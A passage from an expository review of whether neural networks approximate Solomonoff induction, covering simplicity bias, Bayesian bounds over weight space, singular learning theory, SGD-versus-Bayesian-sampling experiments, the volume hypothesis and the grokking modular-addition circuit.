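Teney and colleagues report that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture can raise or lower that complexity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, likewise found that language models tend to generate low-complexity sequences, both with their initial random weights and after training. The untrained models are the relevant ones for the volume claim, since a trained model may have learned this tendency from text.

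But a simple output sequence is weaker evidence than a simple function. A model that kept repeating one token would produce very compressible text, even if its choice of token depended on the prompt in a complicated way.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the sensitivity of the functions that networks compute. The sensitivity of a Boolean function is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. It is 0 for a constant function and about one half for a typical random function. Transformers with random weights tend to have low sensitivity, lower than that of random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The same difference appeared after training on Boolean functions, although whether gradient descent inherits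 the bias of random weights is a separate question.

### Simple functions without short programs, and the reverse

All these experiments use computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. The substitutes often agree, but they disagree about parity, which has a very short program. Applying the definitions to functions of seven bits gives these values:

| Function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Sensitivity | Terms in the shortest OR of ANDs |
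|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the last bit | 21 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Parity | 91 | 1 | 64 |
| Typical random function | About 150 | About 1/2 | Fewer than 64 |

Disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs, lists combinations of input values that make the answer 1. Parity on seven bits needs a separate term for each of the 64 inputs with an odd number of 1s, and no function of seven bits needs more. Parity also has the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. By these two measures it is more complex than a random function, but by Lempel-Ziv complexity it is simpler than a random function and more complex than copying a bit.

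A bias towards low sensitivity is therefore a bias against parity, however short its program. Mingard proves that a simplified network with discrete weights is biased towards functions with short disjunctive normal forms, which also disfavours parity. In that network, the length of a function's shortest form also corresponds to the size of the smallest weights that compute it. Musat's theorem about small weights is similar, but parity is among the simplest functions by its measure and the least simple by Mingard's.

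Lempel-Ziv complexity also doesn't capture everything the networks favour. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on functions obtained by drawing weights at random. The network did better than guessing even on those with the highest Lempel-Ziv scores, but not on truly random functions. They conclude that the network's bias involves a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv complexity. That notion could be closer to program length, but the test doesn't establish this, because the target functions came from the same kind of network and may have been easy to learn for some other reason.

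Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that networks might approximate Solomonoff induction because random weights give probabilities close to the universal prior, though they say the connection needs more theoretical work. Their experiments support only the weaker conclusion that the most probable functions are simple by several measures. A good approximation would also require functions with short programs to be reasonably probable, which an upper bound on probability cannot show.

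### From seven inputs to images

Direct counting works only for very small problems. With ten binary inputs instead of seven, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits. Researchers can study larger networks by considering only their answers on a small set of inputs. Ten images sorted into two classes, for example, can be labelled in only 1,024 ways.

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights 10⁷ times for a network with two hidden layers of 784 neurons and recorded its labels for ten images of handwritten digits. The frequency of each set of labels closely matched the prediction of a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network's random outputs. This agreement supports using the Gaussian process to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting.

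They then applied it to 1,000 photographs and a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. They drew the weights 250 times and compared the estimated probability of each resulting set of labels with its critical sample ratio. This ratio is the fraction of images that a small change would move into another class. Sets of labels with a lower ratio were more probable. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 images of digits and 20,000 draws. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer tanh network made functions with a high ratio much more common.

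These networks are more realistic, but the evidence is less direct. The researchers observed each function on only 1,000 images, and the critical sample ratio measures how densely the boundaries between classes are packed, not program length.

### When the target is complex

A preference for simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, and no learner does better than any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible functions. Goldblum and colleagues respond that data from real problems is disproportionately low in complexity, unlike data drawn uniformly at random.

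Mingard and colleagues measured the effect by training their tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no mistakes, then testing them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit such a training set, and choosing one at random gives an error rate of about 50% on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. The network with σ_w = 1, which had the stronger bias, typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the network with σ_w = 8 typically learned a more complex one.

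Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing on truly random targets, and sometimes did worse. But some useful targets are also complex by the usual measures. One example from Teney and colleagues is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A short program can compute it, but the answer changes with almost every step in the input, so the function has high frequencies. For such tasks, they chose activation functions and weight sizes that favour higher complexity.

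## Would ideal learning over a network's weights be a search over bounded programs?

Gradient descent adjusts one setting of a network's weights. An ideal Bayesian learner would instead keep every possible setting and update the probability of each after every observation, as Solomonoff induction does with programs. Considering this ideal case separates the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

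Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved an error bound for ideal learning over a network's weights that closely resembles Solomonoff's. The paper also proposes, as a pair of unproven conjectures, that such a learner is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over bounded programs.

### A pool of programs of equal length

In Bushnaq's setting, the learner receives a series of inputs, predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each, and then sees the correct label. A random program generates the labels. For a language model, the input would be the text so far and the label would be the next token.

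The pool contains every string of exactly T bits, and each string starts with the same weight, 2⁻ᵀ. Short programs still get more total weight, because more strings contain them followed by unused bits. If T is 1,000 and the machine reads only the first 100 bits of a program, the other 900 can take any values. So 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings behave identically, and together they have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

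To make the pool computable, the machine stops any program that exceeds t steps or s cells of memory. The two-line proof for Solomonoff's mixture then gives, for any program μ* in the pool,

$$\text{total loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } \mu^* \;+\; C(\mu^*)$$

where C(μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest version of μ* that runs within the limits. The losses are expected log losses, summed over all the examples.

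The program that generated the labels may be too slow to be in the pool. In that case, the bound is useful only if some faster program in the pool predicts the labels well enough. Bushnaq assumes such a program exists because people predict many things with feasible amounts of computation, but has no explanation for why this is possible.

The choice of universal machine matters a little more than it does without limits. Another machine can simulate the original, which adds the length of the simulator to the bound. But a program that took t steps on the original may take a constant multiple of t log₂ t steps in simulation, so the new machine needs a higher time limit.

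### From a program to a region of weight space

The argument for networks replaces the strings with settings of the weights. Suppose the network has D weights, each between −L/2 and L/2, and all settings start out equally likely. The settings are the points of a D-dimensional cube, and a function's starting probability is the fraction of the cube's volume taken up by settings that compute it.

The weight settings that compute a function exactly may occupy no volume, because the weights are real numbers and a tiny change in one of them usually changes the output slightly. Bushnaq therefore picks a setting w* and a tolerance ε, and takes the region of settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. If this region fills a fraction v of the cube, specifying it takes C = −log₂ v bits.

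| Bounded programs | Network weights |
|---|---|
| Strings of T bits, all equally likely | Points in a cube, all equally likely |
| Bits that the machine never reads | Changes to the weights that hardly affect the output |
| Fraction of strings that run the program, 2⁻ⁿ | Fraction of the cube in the region, 2⁻ᶜ |
| Program length, n bits | Cost of the region, C bits |

The mixture's probability for all N labels is an average over the whole cube. Leaving out everything except the region can only lower it, and inside the region each label's probability is at least 2⁻ᵋ times the one that w* gives. So the mixture's probability is at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times that of w*, and taking logarithms gives the bound:

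$$\text{total loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } w^* \;+\; C \;+\; N\epsilon$$

For example, suppose w* takes 5,000 bits to specify at a tolerance of 0.001 bits per example. Over a million examples, the learner's total loss is at most 6,000 bits more than that of w*, or 0.006 bits per example. A smaller tolerance reduces the last term but shrinks the region, so the best tolerance depends on the amount of data.

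This proof holds for any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials and even a table with a separate entry for each of 1,000 inputs. If setting each table entry accurately enough takes 5 bits, every function takes about 5,000 bits to specify, whether its program is short or long, and the learner never generalises from one input to another. The bound favours short programs only if the architecture gives them large regions.

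### When the inputs change

Many theorems about learning assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq's bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it still applies if a classifier learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify photographs of animals indoors.

Like Solomonoff's bound, however, this one limits only the total. Suppose the learner sees 100,000 outdoor photographs followed by 1,000 indoor ones, and some setting w*, again at 5,000 bits, predicts both kinds well. The learner's total regret against w* is at most 5,101 bits, but all of it could fall on the indoor photographs. Guessing loses only 1 bit per photograph, so the bound would allow the learner to do no better than guessing on all 1,000. Over a million indoor photographs, it would allow an average regret of only about 0.006 bits each.

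A shortcut can produce this kind of delay. Settings that recognise an animal by the grass behind it may predict the outdoor labels as well as settings that recognise its shape. If the grass settings fill 2⁵⁰ times as much volume, they will dominate the predictions until the indoor labels provide about 50 bits of evidence against them. A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't update on those labels, so the bound doesn't guarantee when its errors would stop.

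Knowing something about future inputs can tighten the bound. If an image classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness, the weights in the region only have to match w* on darker images. The region may then be larger, which lowers C.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how these volumes shrink as the tolerance decreases. A model is singular if different weights can give the same function, or if some small changes to the weights have no effect to a first approximation. Neural networks are singular in both ways.

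Consider a model with two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below 10⁻⁴ form a disc of radius 0.01. The disc covers about 0.008% of the square, which corresponds to 13.6 bits.

Now suppose the loss is (xy)². A network could have this loss if it multiplied its input by x and then by y, and the correct output was always zero. If either weight is zero, the loss is zero whatever the other weight is. The settings with a loss below 10⁻⁴ form a cross along the two axes that covers about 5.6% of the square, which corresponds to 4.2 bits. Both models have two weights and a minimum loss of zero, but the second has about 700 times as much volume at this tolerance.

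| Loss below | Bits for x² + y² | Bits for (xy)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 26.9 | 9.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 40.2 | 16.0 |

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the general law, adapted from Watanabe, for the volume V(ε) near a minimum as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For x² + y², λ is 1 and m is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume and adds one bit. For (xy)², λ is ½ and m is 2. Halving the tolerance then adds slightly less than half a bit because of the logarithm, and the increase approaches half a bit as the tolerance shrinks.

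λ is half the number of weights in a model without singularities but can be far lower in a singular one, so the number of weights is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) relates λ to generalisation, because λ determines how quickly more data rule out weight settings that no longer fit.

Watanabe's main theorem, as Troiani and Murfet state it in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), turns this geometry into a regret. Let Rₙ be the Bayesian mixture's regret against the best setting on n independent examples, measured with natural logarithms. Under certain technical conditions,

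$$R_n \approx \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

and the error in this approximation stays bounded in probability as n grows. The tolerance that matters is about 1/n, because an extra loss of 1/n per example adds up to a constant over n examples. Apart from the smaller terms, doubling the data therefore adds λ bits to the learner's regret. For a million weights without singularities that is 500,000 bits, while a learning coefficient of 1,000 would make it only 1,000.

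λ is the rate at which the number of bits needed to specify a region grows as the data require more precision. It is not a program length, because a program's length doesn't grow with the data. Bushnaq's C is closer to a length, since it is the number of bits needed at one fixed tolerance. C also requires agreement on every input, whereas Watanabe's volume only requires a low average loss on the training distribution. The stricter requirement leaves a smaller region, so generalising to unfamiliar inputs may take more bits. How many more is an open question, as is whether C also follows a law of this kind when ε is small.

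Lau and colleagues estimate λ by running a noisy form of gradient descent that stays near a network's trained weights and multiplying the average rise in loss by n/log n. With a million examples and a rise of 0.01, using natural logarithms, the estimate is about 724. They checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. In an image classifier, training settings that gave lower estimates, such as higher learning rates and smaller batches, also gave better test accuracy.

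### When volume measures circuit size

The size of a region depends on whether the network reuses its weights. Suppose a network computes the parity of 1,000 symbols with small components that each combine two bits, and getting one component right restricts its weights by 30 bits. A feed-forward network that uses each weight only once needs 999 of these components, and getting them all right restricts its weights by about 30,000 bits. For 2,000 symbols, the restriction is about 60,000 bits. It grows with the size of the circuit, although the program for parity is equally short in both cases.

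A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and applies the same weights at every step. It needs only one copy of the component that processes a symbol, plus whatever feeds it the symbols, so about as much has to be specified in its weights for 1,000 symbols as for 2,000. The weights resemble the text of a program with a loop, and the volume is closer to measuring program length.

A single pass through a transformer is between these cases, because each layer applies the same weights at every position but different layers have different weights. The doubling method from the section on expressivity takes ten rounds for 1,024 symbols. An ordinary transformer needs ten layers with separate weights to do this, while a looped transformer can reuse the weights of a single layer. A transformer that writes a chain of thought also reuses all its weights for each new token.

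This informal argument counts the restrictions needed for only one way of computing a function. Other settings of the weights may compute it differently and fill more space.

### Translating between weights and programs

The two kinds of learning are equivalent only if large regions of weight space correspond to short programs, and vice versa.

The step from weights to programs is the easier one, because a computer can simulate a network to any desired precision. Troiani and Murfet prove a version of it for Solomonoff's M. They construct a program that reads coin tosses and does the following:

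1. It starts with the whole space of weights as its current cell.
2. Before each output, it uses some tosses to choose a smaller cell inside the current one, with each cell's probability equal to its share of the prior.
3. It uses more tosses to produce the next output from the model at the centre of that cell.

One of their examples has two weights between 0 and 1 and gives the symbol 1 a probability of (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The program produces its first symbol using the weights at the centre of the square of possible values, where this probability is 5/16. It then picks one of the square's four quarters for the second symbol and one of 64 small squares for the third.

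The cells shrink fast enough that the error at step t is at most 1/t² in the natural logarithm of the probability. These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 2.4 bits, however long the text is. Solomonoff's total loss is therefore at most the Bayesian network learner's total loss plus the length of this program and 2.4 bits. If the examples are independent and meet Watanabe's conditions, this upper bound includes the term λ log n.

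The proof requires a computable model whose probabilities change smoothly with the weights and never fall below some positive minimum. It also uses the unlimited version of Solomonoff's predictor, so it doesn't establish Bushnaq's conjecture that the same result holds for programs with limits on time and memory. Nor does the theorem show that networks are special, because that predictor is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any computable predictor.

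The step from programs to weights would make network learning a search over programs, but no one has proved it for ordinary priors. Bushnaq thinks it is likely to be false for arbitrary architectures, since some cannot simulate a general-purpose computer at all. Transformers with a chain of thought can do so under the conditions covered earlier. Bushnaq originally expected that to be enough, but it was not, because of the weights that the program doesn't use.

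Unused bits don't add to a program's length because the machine never reads them, but unused weights are still part of a network's arithmetic. Suppose a network has a million neurons, stores one bit of a program in each, and has to run a 1,000-bit program. The remaining 999,000 neurons must not disturb the result. A strongly negative bias can keep a neuron's output at zero, but if only half of the neuron's possible settings do this, each unused neuron halves the region of weight settings that run the program, which adds one bit to the program's effective length. The 1,000-bit program then has an effective length of at least a million bits, and so does every other program, so the preference for short ones disappears.

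In Bushnaq's own attempts, each bit of program kept using up more than one bit of volume. If each used 1.5 bits, a 1,000-bit program would have a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The learner's regret would still have a fixed limit, but its prior would penalise length more heavily than Solomonoff's does. Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem by using a custom-built prior, but the conjecture is about a uniform one. Musat's negative result for independently drawn weights is another reason for caution, though it concerns looped networks that grow without limit.

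Errors in the weights that do run the program cause a different problem. Every setting in the region has to give nearly the same output, including settings in which all these weights are slightly wrong. If a small error doubles at each step of a recurrent computation, 1,000 steps require about 1,000 extra bits of precision in each weight whose error grows this way. In the speed prior, by contrast, a running time of 1,000 steps adds a penalty of only about 10 bits in total. A network can prevent this growth by rounding its internal values to exact 0s and 1s at every step, but the weights that do the rounding must also be accurate enough.

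### The size of the constants

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured a volume similar to Bushnaq's for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by an average of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). From these distances they estimated the probability that weights drawn at random from the model's initial distribution would land in the region around the trained weights where predictions change by less than this amount.

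The answer was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or 1.2 billion bits. If C were this large, it would take 120 billion tokens for the bound to guarantee that this term averages 0.01 bits or less per token. Bushnaq's stricter requirement, that predictions agree on every input, could make the number of bits even higher.

The estimate is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits used in an ordinary uncompressed file. One likely reason is that the method tends to underestimate volume. Without a correction that samples the flatter directions more often, the error would be millions of orders of magnitude. The method also measures only the region around one setting, so it leaves out equivalent settings elsewhere, such as those that swap neurons. This omission is minor, since reordering a layer of 1,000 neurons accounts for only about 8,500 bits. Another possible reason is that training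 moved some weights far from their initial range, to values that have very little probability under the initial distribution.

Scherlis and Belrose also interpret the volume as a description length, because a sender who shares the initial distribution with a receiver could transmit the network in a message of that length. Networks that overfitted had longer descriptions than networks that generalised well, and a language model's description grew during training. This ordering fits the analogy with programs, although the descriptions are far longer than a short program. Scherlis and Belrose still think real training is unlikely to sample settings in exact Bayesian proportions.

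### Data that no efficient model can predict

Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), a report for the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, idealises training as picking the single best model from a large class, rather than averaging over settings. A model belongs to the class if polynomial-size circuits can compute the probabilities it gives to texts of n bits, and if it gives no such text a probability below 2^(−nᵏ), for some fixed k.

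Each length can have an unrelated circuit, and Fortnow treats the trained weights as the information that specifies that circuit. The minimum probability reflects a language model's last step, which never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A single pass is too shallow to carry out every computation in the class, so Fortnow assumes the model can also write out its reasoning or run code. The best model has the lowest expected log loss. Fortnow includes a penalty for the model's description length in the general argument, but treats that length as fixed once the number of weights is fixed. Among models of the same size, this version of training therefore does not select for short programs.

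The main theorem concerns cryptographic pseudorandom generators. Such a generator expands a short random seed into a long text that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Let D be the distribution of its outputs and U the uniform distribution, which gives every text of n bits the same probability. If an efficient model μ predicts texts from D at least as well as U does, then μ is almost identical to U:

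$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\mu) \le \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,U) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\mu) \text{ is negligible}$$

KL(D‖μ) is the average regret of μ against D on texts drawn from D. "Negligible" means that it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The proof uses the model's own log loss as a test for randomness:

1. An efficient circuit can compute the log loss of μ on any text.
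2. On texts from the generator, the average loss is at most n bits, because U loses exactly n bits and μ does no worse.
3. If the average loss on real coin tosses were noticeably higher, the loss would distinguish the two kinds of text, and the generator would not be secure.
4. So the average loss on coin tosses is also at most n bits, apart from a negligible amount. The excess over n is exactly KL(U‖μ).

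The minimum probability keeps the loss from becoming enormous on rare texts, which step 3 requires. Even without this minimum, Fortnow proves that μ and U give almost the same probability to every set of texts.

For a generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the uniform model has a regret of 999,744 bits against the true distribution. By the theorem, the best efficient model can do essentially no better, even though the output has a short description.

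Solomonoff induction over bounded programs would do much better on the same text. Its pool contains a fast program for each possible seed, which is the generator with that seed built in. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code. The two results are compatible because averaging over all the programs in the pool is inefficient, even though each program is efficient. Exact Bayesian learning over weights would have the same unrealistic power if the architecture could run the generator and gave each seed a large enough region of weight space.

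Efficient training may be unable to find even Fortnow's best efficient model, for much the same reason as in the encryption example from the first section. Suppose a source encrypts messages with a fixed secret key and outputs each encrypted message followed by the original. An efficient training procedure that always found the best circuit would break the cipher. For a 128-bit key, Solomonoff induction over bounded programs would have a regret of at most 128 bits plus the length of the cipher's code, because it averages over all 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

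## Does gradient descent find simple programs?

On some tasks, gradient descent finds much the same functions as we would get by sampling weights at random until they fitted the training data. Most of the evidence comes from wide networks that classify small images, and the match gets worse when the training data are scarce or mislabelled. Researchers have found a clear algorithm inside a few trained networks, but in others they have found collections of narrow rules or nothing they could interpret.

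### Gradient descent against Bayesian sampling

A Bayesian learner that accepts only a perfect fit can work by drawing weights at random, discarding them if they get any training example wrong, and repeating. It then finds each function that fits the data in proportion to how much of the weight space produces that function. If gradient descent finds functions in the same proportions, its bias towards some functions over others comes from the architecture; otherwise, the optimiser adds its own bias.

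Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They measured the behaviour of gradient descent as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights, and train until the network classifies all 10,000 training images correctly.
2. Record its answers on 100 other images. This string of 100 bits stands for the function.
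3. Repeat a million times, and count how often each string appears.

Random weights almost never classify 10,000 images correctly, so the researchers could not run the Bayesian procedure directly. Instead, they used a Gaussian process that models the random outputs of a very wide network, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done earlier. They conditioned it on the training labels and then drew a million functions from it.

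There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 test images. Gradient descent and the Gaussian process both found the same 913 labellings, which made up 97.7% of the results from gradient descent and 99.96% of those from the Gaussian process. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of each method's results. For these common labellings, the two methods' probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average labelling has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Gradient descent got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%.

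The match is impressive, but the 913 functions are not independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues also found that some images were much harder to classify than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent, so they could estimate a function's probability quite accurately by multiplying the probabilities for the separate images. The agreement therefore largely means that the two methods misclassify each image at about the same rate.

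The researchers found similar correlations for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing, for an LSTM that classified film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent. The training settings still affected the error. With one common variant, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error on digits from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues argue that the architecture explains why these networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser's settings explain smaller differences in how well they generalise.

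Mingard and colleagues explain the match informally. Each function has a region of weight space where the network computes it, and a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger regions probably have larger basins too. They expect this only for learners in which the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

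Randomising 20% of the training labels tested this idea. It made the differences in volume smaller, and the two methods' results matched less closely. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's results, but only 24.3% of those from gradient descent. Average errors were 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore found many functions that a Bayesian learner would almost never choose, and these functions were less accurate.

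All the tasks had two classes and at most 100 test examples. Larger test sets are impractical because doubling the number of examples roughly squares the number of training runs needed. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a later thesis, Mingard concludes that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that training changes their internal representations to suit the task. This limitation matters for program search because a program with several steps needs intermediate results, which a network has to represent somewhere.

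### Drawing weights until they fit

Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the Bayesian procedure directly, without the Gaussian process, on problems small enough to allow it. They drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that these networks generalised well. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. Gradient descent would then generalise mainly because it is more likely to end up in the larger regions.

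Teney and colleagues argue that this result depends on the architecture, not the loss function. They replicated it with a different loss, but could not replicate it with their network that favours no level of complexity. Ordinary networks have weights that fit the data and generalise badly, but random draws seldom produce them.

Peleg and Hein (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from similar experiments, in which gradient descent generalised better than random draws. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Their own experiments covered only two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of draws needed rises so fast. If a random network were equally likely to give any set of labels, fitting 32 images in two classes would take about four billion draws, and fitting 600 images in ten classes would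 take 10⁶⁰⁰. A bias towards simple functions reduces these numbers, but not enough to make large experiments possible.

Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from molecular simulation to study larger training sets. In many of their models, most parameter settings with a low training loss generalised about as well as carefully tuned gradient descent, or better. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

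In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the studies disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, using networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so there are 2 to the power of 75,958 possible networks of that size.

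To estimate how many of these have a given training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It keeps a running estimate g(A, Q) of that number while it walks through weight space:

1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), which steers the walk towards combinations that seem rare.
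3. Increase the estimate for wherever the walk now is, so that it becomes less likely to stay there.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, make the increases smaller and continue.

Once the visits are even, the estimates have cancelled out the real differences in volume, so they measure those differences. Among networks that fit every training image, the test accuracy with the largest g is the one random sampling would almost always give. The longest run took 645 hours.

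For their basic network, Pakman and colleagues found these test accuracies:

| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap on digits shrinks from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and on clothing from 27 to 9. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The trend has exceptions, and with a deeper network the gap on digits grows from 8.3 points to 12.6 as the number of images rises from 300 to 600.

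The results are less consistent when measured by errors instead of correct answers. On digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It also fell on digits when the researchers used small batches, which made gradient descent less accurate.

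Mingard and colleagues found a near-match with 10,000 images, which suggests that the gap may continue to close. They also reported that the correlation tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But their networks had real-valued weights and only two classes to separate, so the two sets of results do not form a single curve.

None of these experiments identifies a program, because they compare only the labels that networks give to a small set of inputs.

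### Building a program up instead of enumerating

A bolder hypothesis, common among researchers who study the internals of networks, is that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. In computer science, program synthesis is a general term for generating programs from examples or specifications. One method is to try every program in turn, but under this hypothesis gradient descent instead constructs a program gradually.

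A "program" here means a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Boolean circuits fit this description, as do Turing machines, whose rules read one cell at a time. A table that lists the answer to every possible input does not.

Building a program up gradually is attractive because it could be faster than searching through candidates. Levin search, described earlier, takes about twice as long for every extra bit of program length. Gradient descent keeps one setting of the weights and improves it, without listing the alternatives. This can work only if weight space contains a path from a trivial program to a useful one along which the loss keeps falling. One suggestion is that programs with parts in common lie close together, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complicated ones. A network could then learn a useful part first and extend it later. Nobody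 has proved that ordinary architectures have this property.

It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a program. Weights are continuous, while programs are discrete, and changing one instruction can change everything a program does. If we gradually change the weights from ones that carry out one procedure to ones that carry out another, the network's outputs change smoothly, and there is no obvious point where the first procedure stops and the second begins. Without a definition that handles such cases, the hypothesis rests mainly on examples.

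One example is InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Olah and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between its layers and found that a unit that responds to cars receives strong input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Those units depend on units for simpler shapes and edges, and the network uses the same edge detectors for many other objects. This looks more like a program with shared subroutines than a set of separate templates for each category. However, these units are only a small part of the network, and the researchers identified them largely by looking at the images that activated them.

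### An algorithm in a modular-addition network

The clearest example is a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The network first memorised the training pairs. It answered them all correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs was no better than chance, which was under 1%. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

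Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network was computing its answers. It treats each number as an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations:

1. The first layer of weights converts a into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few whole numbers k, and does the same for b. Each k places the numbers around a circle in a different order.
2. The middle of the network multiplies and adds these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the standard identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine.
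3. For every possible answer c, the network computes a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

A single k would be enough with perfect precision, but it leaves almost no margin. In the example of 70 and 60, k = 1 gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1, and 16 and 18 a score of 0.998. With k = 40, the closest competitors are 65 and 82, also at 0.998, while 16 and 18 score −0.61. Because 113 is prime, every k has a pair of near misses, but different values of k usually have different pairs, so adding the scores for several values of k widens the margin.

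This is much stronger evidence than test accuracy. The circular pattern is visible in the weights, and the researchers could check each part of the explanation by removing components and measuring the effect on the answers. The pattern is absent early in training and develops while the network still relies on memorised answers. Accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps as the memorised answers disappear.

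Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the training loss alone does little to move the network from one to the other. Here, weight decay drove the change. A table of 3,830 answers contains about 26,000 bits of information, whereas the circular method uses the same few waves for every pair. The experiment therefore supports the idea that weight decay can push a network towards a more compact procedure, which Musat proved only for the best possible weights of an idealised architecture. It does not show that gradient descent favours compact procedures without weight decay.

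Gradient descent learned a lookup table before it learned the circular method, which is a problem for any close comparison with Solomonoff induction. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, and a learner that gave short programs higher prior probability would have favoured it over a table long before seeing 3,830 examples. The circular method also isn't the shortest program in an ordinary programming language. It suits a network because a network can easily combine waves but has no built-in operation for remainders.

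### Many small rules, and representations nobody can read

Results on arithmetic in large language models have been less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind simple arithmetic in several of these models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single general algorithm. The bag is a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of certain answers.

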